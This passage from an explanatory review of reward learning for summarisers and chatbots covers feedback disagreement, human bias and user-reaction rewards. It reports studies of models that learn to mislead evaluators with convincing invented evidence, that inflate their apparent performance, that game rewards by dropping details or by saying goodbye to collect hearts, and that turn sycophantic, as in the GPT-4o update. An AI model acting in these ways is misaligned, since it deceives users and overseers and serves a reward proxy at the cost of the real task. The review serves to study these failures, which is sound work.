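where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values. A wide range suggests that something missing from the input affects people's choices. The developer can inspect those options, or rank options by a low percentile of their range, which favours ones that few people would rate badly.

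Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a collection of chatbot conversations from Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers trained the reward models on both halves without labelling which was which. They then gave the models pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful.

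| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of values, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking by a low percentile. Ranking by the mean gave worse results than the ordinary model. The ranges also showed that the data mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In the first version, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness comparisons alone and 77% for the harmlessness ones, but only 53% for the two together. The results are encouraging, but the researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on them.

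For the company article, ranking by a low percentile would place the summary of both layoffs and profits, which is worth 6 to each reader, above the summaries worth 8 to one and 4 to the other. But the pooled comparisons of these three summaries aren't enough to learn that ranking, because the readers split evenly on every pair, and equal means fit such data perfectly whatever the standard deviations are. Comparisons with other summaries could supply the missing information. Even then, the range would not show whether it came from mistakes, changing moods or different readers, or which summary to give to whom. Learning these things requires a model with separate rewards.

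### Training on easy and hard comparisons

To avoid the problems disagreement causes, a developer might train only on comparisons where people agree. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this on the comparisons from the 2020 experiment that more than one labeller had judged. In one comparison, all 22 labellers rejected a summary that ended with a plea for help, while in another, 22 labellers split evenly between two summaries of a post about planning a road trip.

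Researchers trained a reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one covering the range of agreement in the original data, and a random sample. They tested each model on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on the full range was the most accurate and improved fastest, while the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst.

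Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Full range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
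| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor suggest that people agree when one summary is much better, so a reward model trained only on high-agreement pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. A model trained on pairs with the full range of agreement had the best correlations for coherence and relevance, which they consider the hardest qualities to measure. But its correlation with factual consistency was less than half that of the model trained on high-agreement pairs, so a developer worried about invented facts might not want to use it.

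They then trained a small summariser with each reward model. The full-range model produced the highest ROUGE scores before the summariser began to overfit, and the low-agreement model produced the lowest. With the high-agreement model, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L did not rise. The choice of comparisons therefore changed how much the summaries overlapped with the reference summaries, but nobody judged them, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers would have liked them better.

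The labellers had also trained to apply a single standard, so many of their even splits were probably between summaries of similar quality. Among users, an even split could equally mean that two groups want different things. Filtering for high agreement would remove every comparison in the pooled table for the employee and the investor.

### Separating wants from mistakes

Even a reader who always gave the same answer might be making the same mistake every time. Suppose a short summary is worth 5 to her and a long one 4, but length impresses her, so the long one seems 2 points better than it is. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, she picks the long summary 73% of the time. Two explanations fit her choices exactly. A developer who assumes she has no bias concludes that the long summary is worth 1 point more, while one who assumes a bias of 2 points concludes, correctly, that it is worth 1 point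 less.

Armstrong and Mindermann (*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, 2017) model a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Watching the person for longer can't reveal her reward, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of what she would do in every situation.

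Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't work out what a person wants by choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour, as scientists often do with competing explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. One very simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she wants the exact opposite of what she seems to want and always gets it wrong. That explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only reverses both the reward and the planner. Similarly, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same probabilities if a developer reverses the sign of every reward and assumes that people tend to choose the summary with the lower reward.

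They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, since it must specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. This part of the argument is weaker, because a true account of someone's wants and biases could be complicated and still be the shortest way to reproduce her behaviour. But even then, simplicity would give little reason to prefer her real wants to their opposites.

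Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a developer needs normative assumptions, or beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. These can't come from behaviour alone. People must already share some of them, because they often agree on when someone else is being irrational. The post *Normative assumptions need not be complex* adds that a simple assumption can be enough to single out a complicated reward.

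### How much a developer has to assume

*Recovering utility* (2023) allows people's errors to take almost any form, provided that they are more likely to choose the option they prefer than the one they don't. This assumption rules out a reader who wants the opposite of what she chooses, and it may be enough for many purposes. If a reader picks the better summary 60% of the time and her errors are independent, the majority of 101 answers will be right about 98% of the time. But a reader who is impressed by length breaks the assumption, and asking her 101 times would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

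*Time will tell* (2018), an economics paper, makes a related point about random errors in people's choices. Researchers can't infer preferences from choices without assuming how these errors are distributed, and they can reach any conclusion by picking suitable assumptions. The paper proposes recording how long people take to choose, because they tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. Response times could also recover some of the information about strength of preference that comparisons lose. With summaries, though, a slow answer may only mean that the texts were long.

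No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters how much a small mistake in the model distorts the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, when the possible actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour. However, their proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the developer observed.

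The good result requires behaviour to respond smoothly to the reward. Roughly, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most

(2/c) × the KL divergence between the real and the assumed behaviour

where c measures how strongly behaviour responds to the reward. Halving the divergence halves this limit, so better models of human error should lead to better rewards. The reader who is impressed by length illustrates this. If the developer assumes a bias of 1.5 instead of 2, the inferred difference between the summaries is off by only 0.5 and still favours the short one. Experiments with simulated biases, and with people playing a game of landing a spacecraft, supported the optimistic result.

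Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They worked out exactly which departures from an assumed model keep the error in the inferred reward below a given limit, and concluded that very mild departures can cause very large errors. This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, whose guarantee holds only under their smoothness condition. Neither group studied summaries, so it is unclear which result is the better guide to readers' choices.

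Ignoring bias is risky too. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming people are rational can lead to worse conclusions than learning nothing from their behaviour, whereas a correct model of their biases makes that behaviour more informative. But learning the biases from data is difficult. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) used a neural network to learn them on tasks where some of the rewards were already known. The network learned something about the biases, but so imprecisely that a fixed, slightly wrong model of rationality worked better.

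A developer could try to measure the bias towards length by having readers compare summaries that give the same information at different lengths. But this works only if the extra words don't help readers, and some may find a longer summary easier to follow.

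## When the person giving feedback has not read the source

A reader can also prefer the worse summary because she lacks information. In the 2020 OpenAI experiment, labellers read each post before they compared summaries of it, whereas users ask for a summary to avoid reading the source. Users can judge whether the summary is clear and its tone suits them, but often not whether it is true or what it leaves out.

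Suppose an article reports that a company's profits rose 12% this year and that the company expects a loss next year. One summary gives both facts, and another gives only the rise in profits. Both are fluent and accurate. An investor who sees only the shorter one has no reason to suspect anything is missing, so she gives it the same thumbs-up she would have given the complete one. A reward model trained on such reactions would learn to score the two summaries equally.

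Showing her both summaries would help her notice omissions, because the complete one includes what the other leaves out. But it wouldn't tell her which facts are invented. If one summary reports 400 lost jobs and the other 4,000, she can see that they disagree but not which is right. She may even prefer the summary with the invented fact. Suppose she values a summary of the layoffs and the recall at 8, and another summary replaces the recall with an invented pay rise, which she would value at 5 if it were real. The second summary seems worth 10 to her, so under the Bradley-Terry formula she picks it 88% of the time.

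Such errors reached readers through an iPhone feature that used AI to summarise news notifications. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) describes an alert with the BBC's logo which falsely told some users that Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing an insurance executive, had shot himself. Another named Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts final before it was played. Nothing in the wording showed that these alerts were wrong, but the BBC could recognise the errors because it knew what its journalists had reported. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the broadcaster complained in December, and Apple suspended the feature for all news and entertainment apps in January 2025. The case is not evidence about reward training, since a summariser can make such mistakes however its developers trained it.

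### What hidden information does to the reward

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a person sees only part of what a system did, forms a belief about the rest, and gives noisy feedback based on that belief. They prove that, under certain conditions, training on this feedback must produce a system that makes its performance look better than it is (deceptive inflation), goes too far in justifying its behaviour to make an impression (overjustification), or both. A summariser inflates its performance if it invents the pay rise, and overjustifies if it fills its limited space with quotations to prove its accuracy and so has no room for the recall.

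A developer could try to correct for what the person giving feedback can't see. Lang and colleagues found that if the developer knows exactly what is hidden from that person and accounts for it, the feedback is sometimes enough to determine the reward, apart from a constant that makes no difference. In other realistic cases, several different rewards still fit the feedback equally well.

For example, suppose two employees read a summary that reports a pay rise, and each believes it is 90% likely to be true. One values the summary at 5 if it is true and −5 if it is false, so its expected value is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 4. The other enjoys reading it and values it at 4 either way. Both would give the same feedback, so a developer couldn't tell which of them cared about the truth, even knowing exactly how much they trusted the summary.

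### Confident wording and missed errors

Even people who have the source often fail to check it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers judge 900 texts, most of them written by language models. The texts included summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, while another marked which of ten kinds of error it contained.

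The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most. False statements and misrepresentations of the source lowered it much less, so an overall rating can hide them even though they are among the worst faults a summary can have.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or assertively. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared their findings with the crowd workers'. The crowd workers reported too few false statements and misrepresentations of the source, especially in the assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

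Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68). Confident wording may not have caused the higher ratings, because good texts may also sound more confident. But a reward model trained on the ratings would probably learn to favour confident wording either way. The researchers' own checks were not strictly unbiased, and the results combine three tasks, so the size of the effect for summaries alone is uncertain. Hosking and colleagues think that trained and well-motivated annotators could reduce the problem. OpenAI had such labellers in 2020, but a product's users are not trained to check summaries.

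### When approval rises but correctness does not

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on feedback makes errors harder to notice. The tasks were question answering and programming, not summarising. In the first task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could look at the story, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. In the second task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

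Wen and colleagues recruited 35 people for the question-answering task and 10 students for the programming task, and used 250 problems for each. They trained the question-answering model on two reward models. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on such tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
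|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the untrained models', so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. Before training, the question-answering model also invented evidence, but often clumsily, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

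Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that serious bugs may explain much of this result. They found that the reward models for the question-answering task received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story. The model in training received only about the first 480 tokens of the story. When they used GPT-4o to check, it classified this as too little to identify the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The model in training therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have recognised a correct answer.

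Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three cases, the one with general chatbot comparisons. They used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. With the same newer model but without the whole story, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues told them that the limit on the reward models' information was deliberate, because human evaluators also have limited information.

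The criticism makes the original experiment a poor guide to ordinary training, in which a reward model can usually see the source. It matters less for a summariser trained on the reactions of users who haven't read the source, because those users, much like the reward models in the experiment, judge without seeing it. The summariser sees the whole document, so it has the information it needs to be accurate. Neither experiment tested a model that has this information with a judge that lacks it. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the incentive is in practice.

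### Checking a book in parts

If a source is too long for people to check a summary of it, a developer can divide it into passages short enough for them to check a summary of each. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did this with novels averaging over 100,000 words in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a book, but about two and a half minutes to read one passage and a minute and a half to compare two summaries of it.

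Their system first divided a book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens each, and a version of GPT-3 summarised every passage. The model then summarised these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary of the whole book remained. Most books needed four rounds. Where space allowed, the model also received summaries of the preceding text. Labellers compared summaries from different rounds, and Wu and colleagues used these comparisons to train a reward model and then the summariser, much as in 2020.

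"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" tested its system on 40 popular books published in 2020. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15% got a 5. On average, its summaries were still much worse than the labellers'.

Ratings for whole books were also lower than those for any single step, partly because errors accumulate. If each step keeps an important detail 80% of the time, the detail survives four steps only 41% of the time.

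Some information is also impossible to judge from one passage. An early detail in a mystery may seem trivial until the ending. Small signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even though together they form a main theme of the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. The rest of the chapter would have made the meaning clear. The book summaries also tended to read like lists of events.

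After the first round, labellers judged each summary only against the summaries it was based on. If those contained the mistaken marriage proposal, a labeller would have counted a summary that repeated it as accurate. So above the lowest level, the labellers hadn't read the source either. Wu and colleagues considered letting them consult the book, but this would have complicated the work, and their model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. They kept the intermediate summaries, which let a person trace a doubtful statement back to the original passage.

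Wu and colleagues also tested whether labellers' time would be better spent writing summaries for the model to imitate than comparing summaries, a question the 2020 experiment had left open. On short passages, 5,000 written summaries plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 written summaries. With twice as much data in each case, the mixture was clearly better. A comparison also took about a third as long as writing a summary.

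### Rewarding what the source supports

Another response is to have a program check the summary against the source. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used a classifier for textual entailment, which is whether one text supports another. The classifier reads the article and the whole summary, and estimates the probability P that the article supports the summary. The reward is

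R = (1 − α) log P − α log(π / π_start)

The second term is the KL penalty, and α sets the balance between the two terms. If the classifier assigns a 90% probability that the article supports the summary, log P is −0.11; at 10%, it is −2.30. The method needs no reference summaries or human comparisons during this stage of training.

Roit and colleagues used BBC articles from the XSum collection, in which the reference summary is each article's opening sentence and the summariser is given only the rest. The opening sentence often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article, so a model that imitates these summaries learns to add unsupported details. Three people judged each summary of 100 test articles. The table shows how often they answered yes to each question, and the average summary length across the full test set.

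| Training | Supported by the article | Covers what is important | Concise | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |

The share of supported summaries doubled with the weaker KL penalty, and people also thought these summaries covered the important content better. This version also sampled its words more randomly, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. The summaries became about 18% shorter.

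Part of the gain came from summaries that left out details or made them vaguer. Roit and colleagues looked at 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the summariser had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or a reason. For example, it first wrote that two people had been arrested on suspicion of manslaughter, but later left out the suspected offence. In 13 cases, it had replaced a specific detail with a vaguer one, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. The smallest summariser, with 220 million parameters, left out much more and wrote summaries about half as long as the references. Roit and colleagues describe this as hacking the reward.

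The human ratings suggest that the larger model removed more bad detail than good. But XSum summaries are only one sentence long, and a yes-or-no question about important content may not detect the loss of a smaller fact that a particular reader needed.

The classifier was also much more lenient than the human judges. It accepted 95% of the summaries from the version with the weaker penalty, while people's answers were positive only 57% of the time. This gap was almost as wide before reinforcement learning, at 64% against 27%, so training on the classifier probably didn't create it. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as names, numbers and job titles. One summary correctly called Kevin O'Malley an ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. The classifier had accepted most of these errors, perhaps because it relied on facts it had learned elsewhere, so the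 reward couldn't discourage them.

Roit and colleagues also compared their method with the 2020 summariser on Reddit posts, using a separate measure that checks answers to questions about a summary against the source. The model trained on entailment scored 77.6, the 2020 summariser 74.2 and a model trained only by imitation 74.3. By this measure, training on human preferences had not made summaries better supported by the source than imitation did, even though accuracy was one of the labellers' criteria. However, the 2020 summaries were about a third longer than the imitation model's, which left more room for mistakes.

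### Faithful summaries that omit what matters

Newer models still add unsupported claims. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and payers. Unsupported claims were the main failure for all three models, none of which is now its maker's newest. Giving the models related information from a database of medical research raised an automatic faithfulness score by only 0.013, which was statistically significant but too small to suggest that more information solves the problem. The score came from an entailment classifier, so it may share the weaknesses that Roit and colleagues found.

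A useless system can also score highly for faithfulness. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested models on questions about long documents and points out that a model that refused every question would score 100%, because it would never invent anything. When the researchers told ChatGPT-5-mini not to make things up, its faithfulness rose in the same cases where it failed to find the answer. They recommend always measuring faithfulness together with how much of the required information a model finds. For a summary, that means first deciding which information is required, which depends on the reader.

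We can't use an entailment reward to make that decision. The company article fully supports all three summaries of its layoffs, profits and recall, so even a perfect classifier would score them equally. The classifier would reject the invented pay rise without the employee's help. But leaving out a fact doesn't make the remaining sentences unsupported, so the summary that told the investor about this year's profits but not next year's expected loss would also get the top score.

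## Rewards from the reactions of real users

Labellers follow the developer's instructions, so a reward model trained on their choices learns the developer's idea of a good answer. Han and colleagues at Meta argued that this approach stops working once a chatbot serves a very large public, whose goals and values often differ from the labellers'. Their method, reinforcement learning from user feedback (RLUF), also trains on the reactions of the chatbot's users, which they presented as a practical proxy for satisfaction.

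The same argument applies to summaries, since a labeller rarely knows why a particular person is reading. However, the evidence comes from deployed chatbots and recommendation feeds, and not all of its lessons apply to summarisers.

### Choosing a reaction to reward

Users of Meta's chatbot could leave a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down on a reply. Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction, and they chose the heart. To check the link with long-term satisfaction, they looked at which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users who had marked a 10 percentage point higher share of replies with a heart on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active. The same difference in the share marked with a thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and with a thumbs-down, 7%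 lower odds.

This is only a correlation, since people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back. It is also weak at the scale relevant here, because users leave hearts on about 0.1% of replies, and doubling that rate would add only 0.1 percentage points.

The researchers collected a million replies and labelled each 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. They raised the share of replies with hearts to 10%, because a model could otherwise be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. The reward model read up to ten turns of the conversation and estimated the probability p that the reply would get a heart. Its penalty was −log p if the reply got a heart and −log(1 − p) if it didn't.

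This method needs no comparisons, which suits users who see only one reply. To measure the information lost, Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons and discarded one answer from each pair. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs. However, every label in that test came from someone who had made a judgement, whereas in the chatbot data a reply gets a 0 whether the user hated it or loved it and didn't react.

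The reward model predicted heart reactions well. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that had not, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta measured when testing those versions on users. However, it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for tone and style. A summariser trained on such a reward would need a separate check for factual accuracy.

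### What happened in the live test

Han and colleagues combined three reward models. One predicted helpfulness from annotators' comparisons, one penalised unsafe replies, and one predicted heart reactions from users. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and changing only the weight on hearts. Each version then answered at least a million messages from randomly assigned users.

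| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 9.7% increase is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent although one user can send many.

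The helpfulness scores come from the reward model, not from users in the live test. Han and colleagues report falls of 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a scale whose zero is arbitrary, so the differences in score are easier to interpret. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring reply about 56% of the time when the gap is 0.25, and about 52% of the time when it is 0.07. By this measure, the loss of helpfulness was modest, though the reward model may have its own errors.

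The chatbot trained with the larger weight also began to end conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and it did so again after each further message. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, because people often leave one when they finish a conversation. The reward model learned that farewells predict hearts, so training rewarded the chatbot for saying goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

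The farewells explain little of the increase in hearts. If the extra 2.1% of replies containing "bye" each drew twice the average number of hearts, they would add only about 2% to the total. Much of the rest probably came from a warmer tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Reply length hardly changed because the researchers had made sure the reward model's scores depended little on it.

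Han and colleagues found that lowering the weight on hearts effectively limited the problem. They also suggested rewarding hearts only when a reply scores highly for helpfulness, so that the chatbot could still say goodbye at the end of a conversation but would not be rewarded for doing so in the middle.

### Four biases in user reactions

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta project, which trained chatbots to play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a model of annotators' comparisons. The researchers also trained models to predict user behaviour, such as leaving a thumbs-up or sending another message within ten minutes, but concluded that four biases made these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward.

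Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the answer that followed, so the models favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model could predict reactions by recognising the activity instead of judging the reply. The models also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

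A summariser that writes one text and stops can't gain reward by saying goodbye, but it could face a version of the problem with activities. Suppose readers give a thumbs-up to 4% of summaries of sports victories and 1% of summaries of job losses, regardless of the summaries' quality. A reward model could predict reactions fairly well by recognising the topic. This wouldn't favour one summary of an article over another if both made the topic equally clear. But the summariser could gain reward by making bad news sound like good news, and the reward model would have learned little about what makes a summary good.

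The project's twelfth version also failed in live use. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On internal conversations the figure was only 43.7%. When users tried the new version, engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to a reward model, and cite it as one reason for using user signals more cautiously. This failure is weaker evidence against those signals than the four biases are, because the reward came mainly from annotators' comparisons.

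They now use predictions of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation only to help rank candidate replies. The system writes several replies to a message, scores them and keeps the best one for the next model to imitate. This limits how much a bias can change the chatbot's behaviour, as long as the selection isn't repeated too often. Meta's heart experiment also chose the best of four replies at a time, but repeated this over about 10,000 training steps, and the chatbot learned to exploit the reward.

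### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post from that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI did not blame the ratings alone, because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately.

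OpenAI released the update after automatic evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. A trial that measures only user approval is badly suited to detecting sycophancy, because users can approve of sycophantic answers.

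A summariser has less room for flattery than a chatbot, but it can still slant a summary towards what readers hope to hear, for instance by leaving out a company's expected loss.

### How few users react

Explicit feedback is rare even among people who use a system for work. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used a coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated only about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers also used a language model to detect positive or negative sentiment in the developers' next messages. They found it in about 8% of turns, and most of it was negative.

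This greatly increases the amount of feedback, but not all of it is accurate. The language model's classification matched human judgement in 75% of a sample. Developers with a higher average sentiment were more likely to keep using the assistant, but the correlation was only 0.15. Nam and colleagues note that a user may be satisfied with a subtly wrong answer, or frustrated by a correct one she doesn't understand.

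Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, counted signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant.

| Sign of dissatisfaction | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeating the request | 10,337 |
| Rephrasing the request | 4,773 |
| Replying too quickly to have read the answer properly | 756 |
| Complaining | 199 |
| Dismissing the answer | 187 |
| Pressing the dislike button | 65 |

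Repeated requests outnumbered dislikes by about 160 to 1. Feedback that users give less deliberately is harder to interpret. For example, a quick reply may only mean that the user found what she needed in the first line.

The researchers then tested whether language models could predict users' reactions to 2,000 answers, half with positive feedback and half with negative. The best of 26 existing models was right 75.3% of the time, but it correctly classified only 61.5% of the answers that users had disliked. Another model correctly classified 99.7% of the answers users had liked but only 11.6% of those they had disliked. A developer who used such a model to judge answers in place of users would miss much of what annoys users, including verbosity, the most common fault in the negative examples.

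A reward model trained on about 17,000 reactions did slightly better overall, at 77.2%, and recognised 72.4% of the disliked answers. Hong and colleagues also tried several ways of prompting the existing models, but only one helped consistently. They asked each model to infer what kind of user it was dealing with before judging the answer, which raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points across five models. This suggests that how good an answer is depends partly on who receives it.

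Rare reactions cause another problem if some groups react more often than others. Suppose equal numbers of employees and investors read summaries of the company article. Each group gives a thumbs-up only to its favourite summary, but 4% of employees who see their favourite do so, compared with 1% of investors who see theirs. If the developer shows both summaries equally often to both groups, the employees' favourite gets a thumbs-up 2% of the time and the investors' favourite 0.5% of the time. A reward model would learn that the employees' favourite is four times as likely to please, although the readers are evenly split.

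### Learning from the next message

A user's next message can be more informative than a button press, because the user may explain what was wrong. Liu and colleagues labelled the user messages in 109 chatbot conversations and found feedback in more than half of those in later turns. Most of it was negative. Users rephrased their requests, pointed out mistakes or asked for something the answer had left out.

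Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. In one of the two collections, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get a chatbot to do something harmful, and users were praising it for complying. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reinforce some harmful ones.

Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models to favour the kinds of answers that users had praised and avoid the kinds they had criticised. One model improved, but the other barely changed on a test of short questions and got worse on a test of longer, more complex ones.

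Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each criticised answer using the user's complaint, and trained the two models to imitate the rewritten answers. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini also answered the original requests without seeing the complaints. Training on the rewritten answers gave better results on the short questions in three of four cases, but worse results on the complex ones in all four. The researchers suggest that the complex requests were already clear, so learning to guess at unstated wishes may have made the models follow those requests less closely.

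A request to summarise an article usually leaves a lot unstated, so complaints could be especially useful for training summarisers. If an employee replies "you left out the layoffs", she identifies what was missing, which a thumbs-down would not. But if a developer uses her complaint to train one summariser for everyone, it will also include the layoffs in summaries for investors, who may not want them.

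Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, had more success with one of the collections that Liu and colleagues used. They first had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages, and it found that 82% were neutral, 17% negative and only 1% positive. They then filtered a larger set, discarded the unclear cases and kept 186,000 answers with four levels of feedback, from rejection (1) to clear satisfaction (4). Their reward model estimates the probability that the feedback exceeds each of the first three levels, and its score is

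R = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, which is the expected level of feedback.

The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, performed about as well as conventional reward models. On the hardest part of a test designed to catch models that rely on length or style, it picked the better answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional models. On another standard test, it scored lower than seven of the eight. With the same amount of data, reward models trained on feedback from ten times as many users were consistently better.

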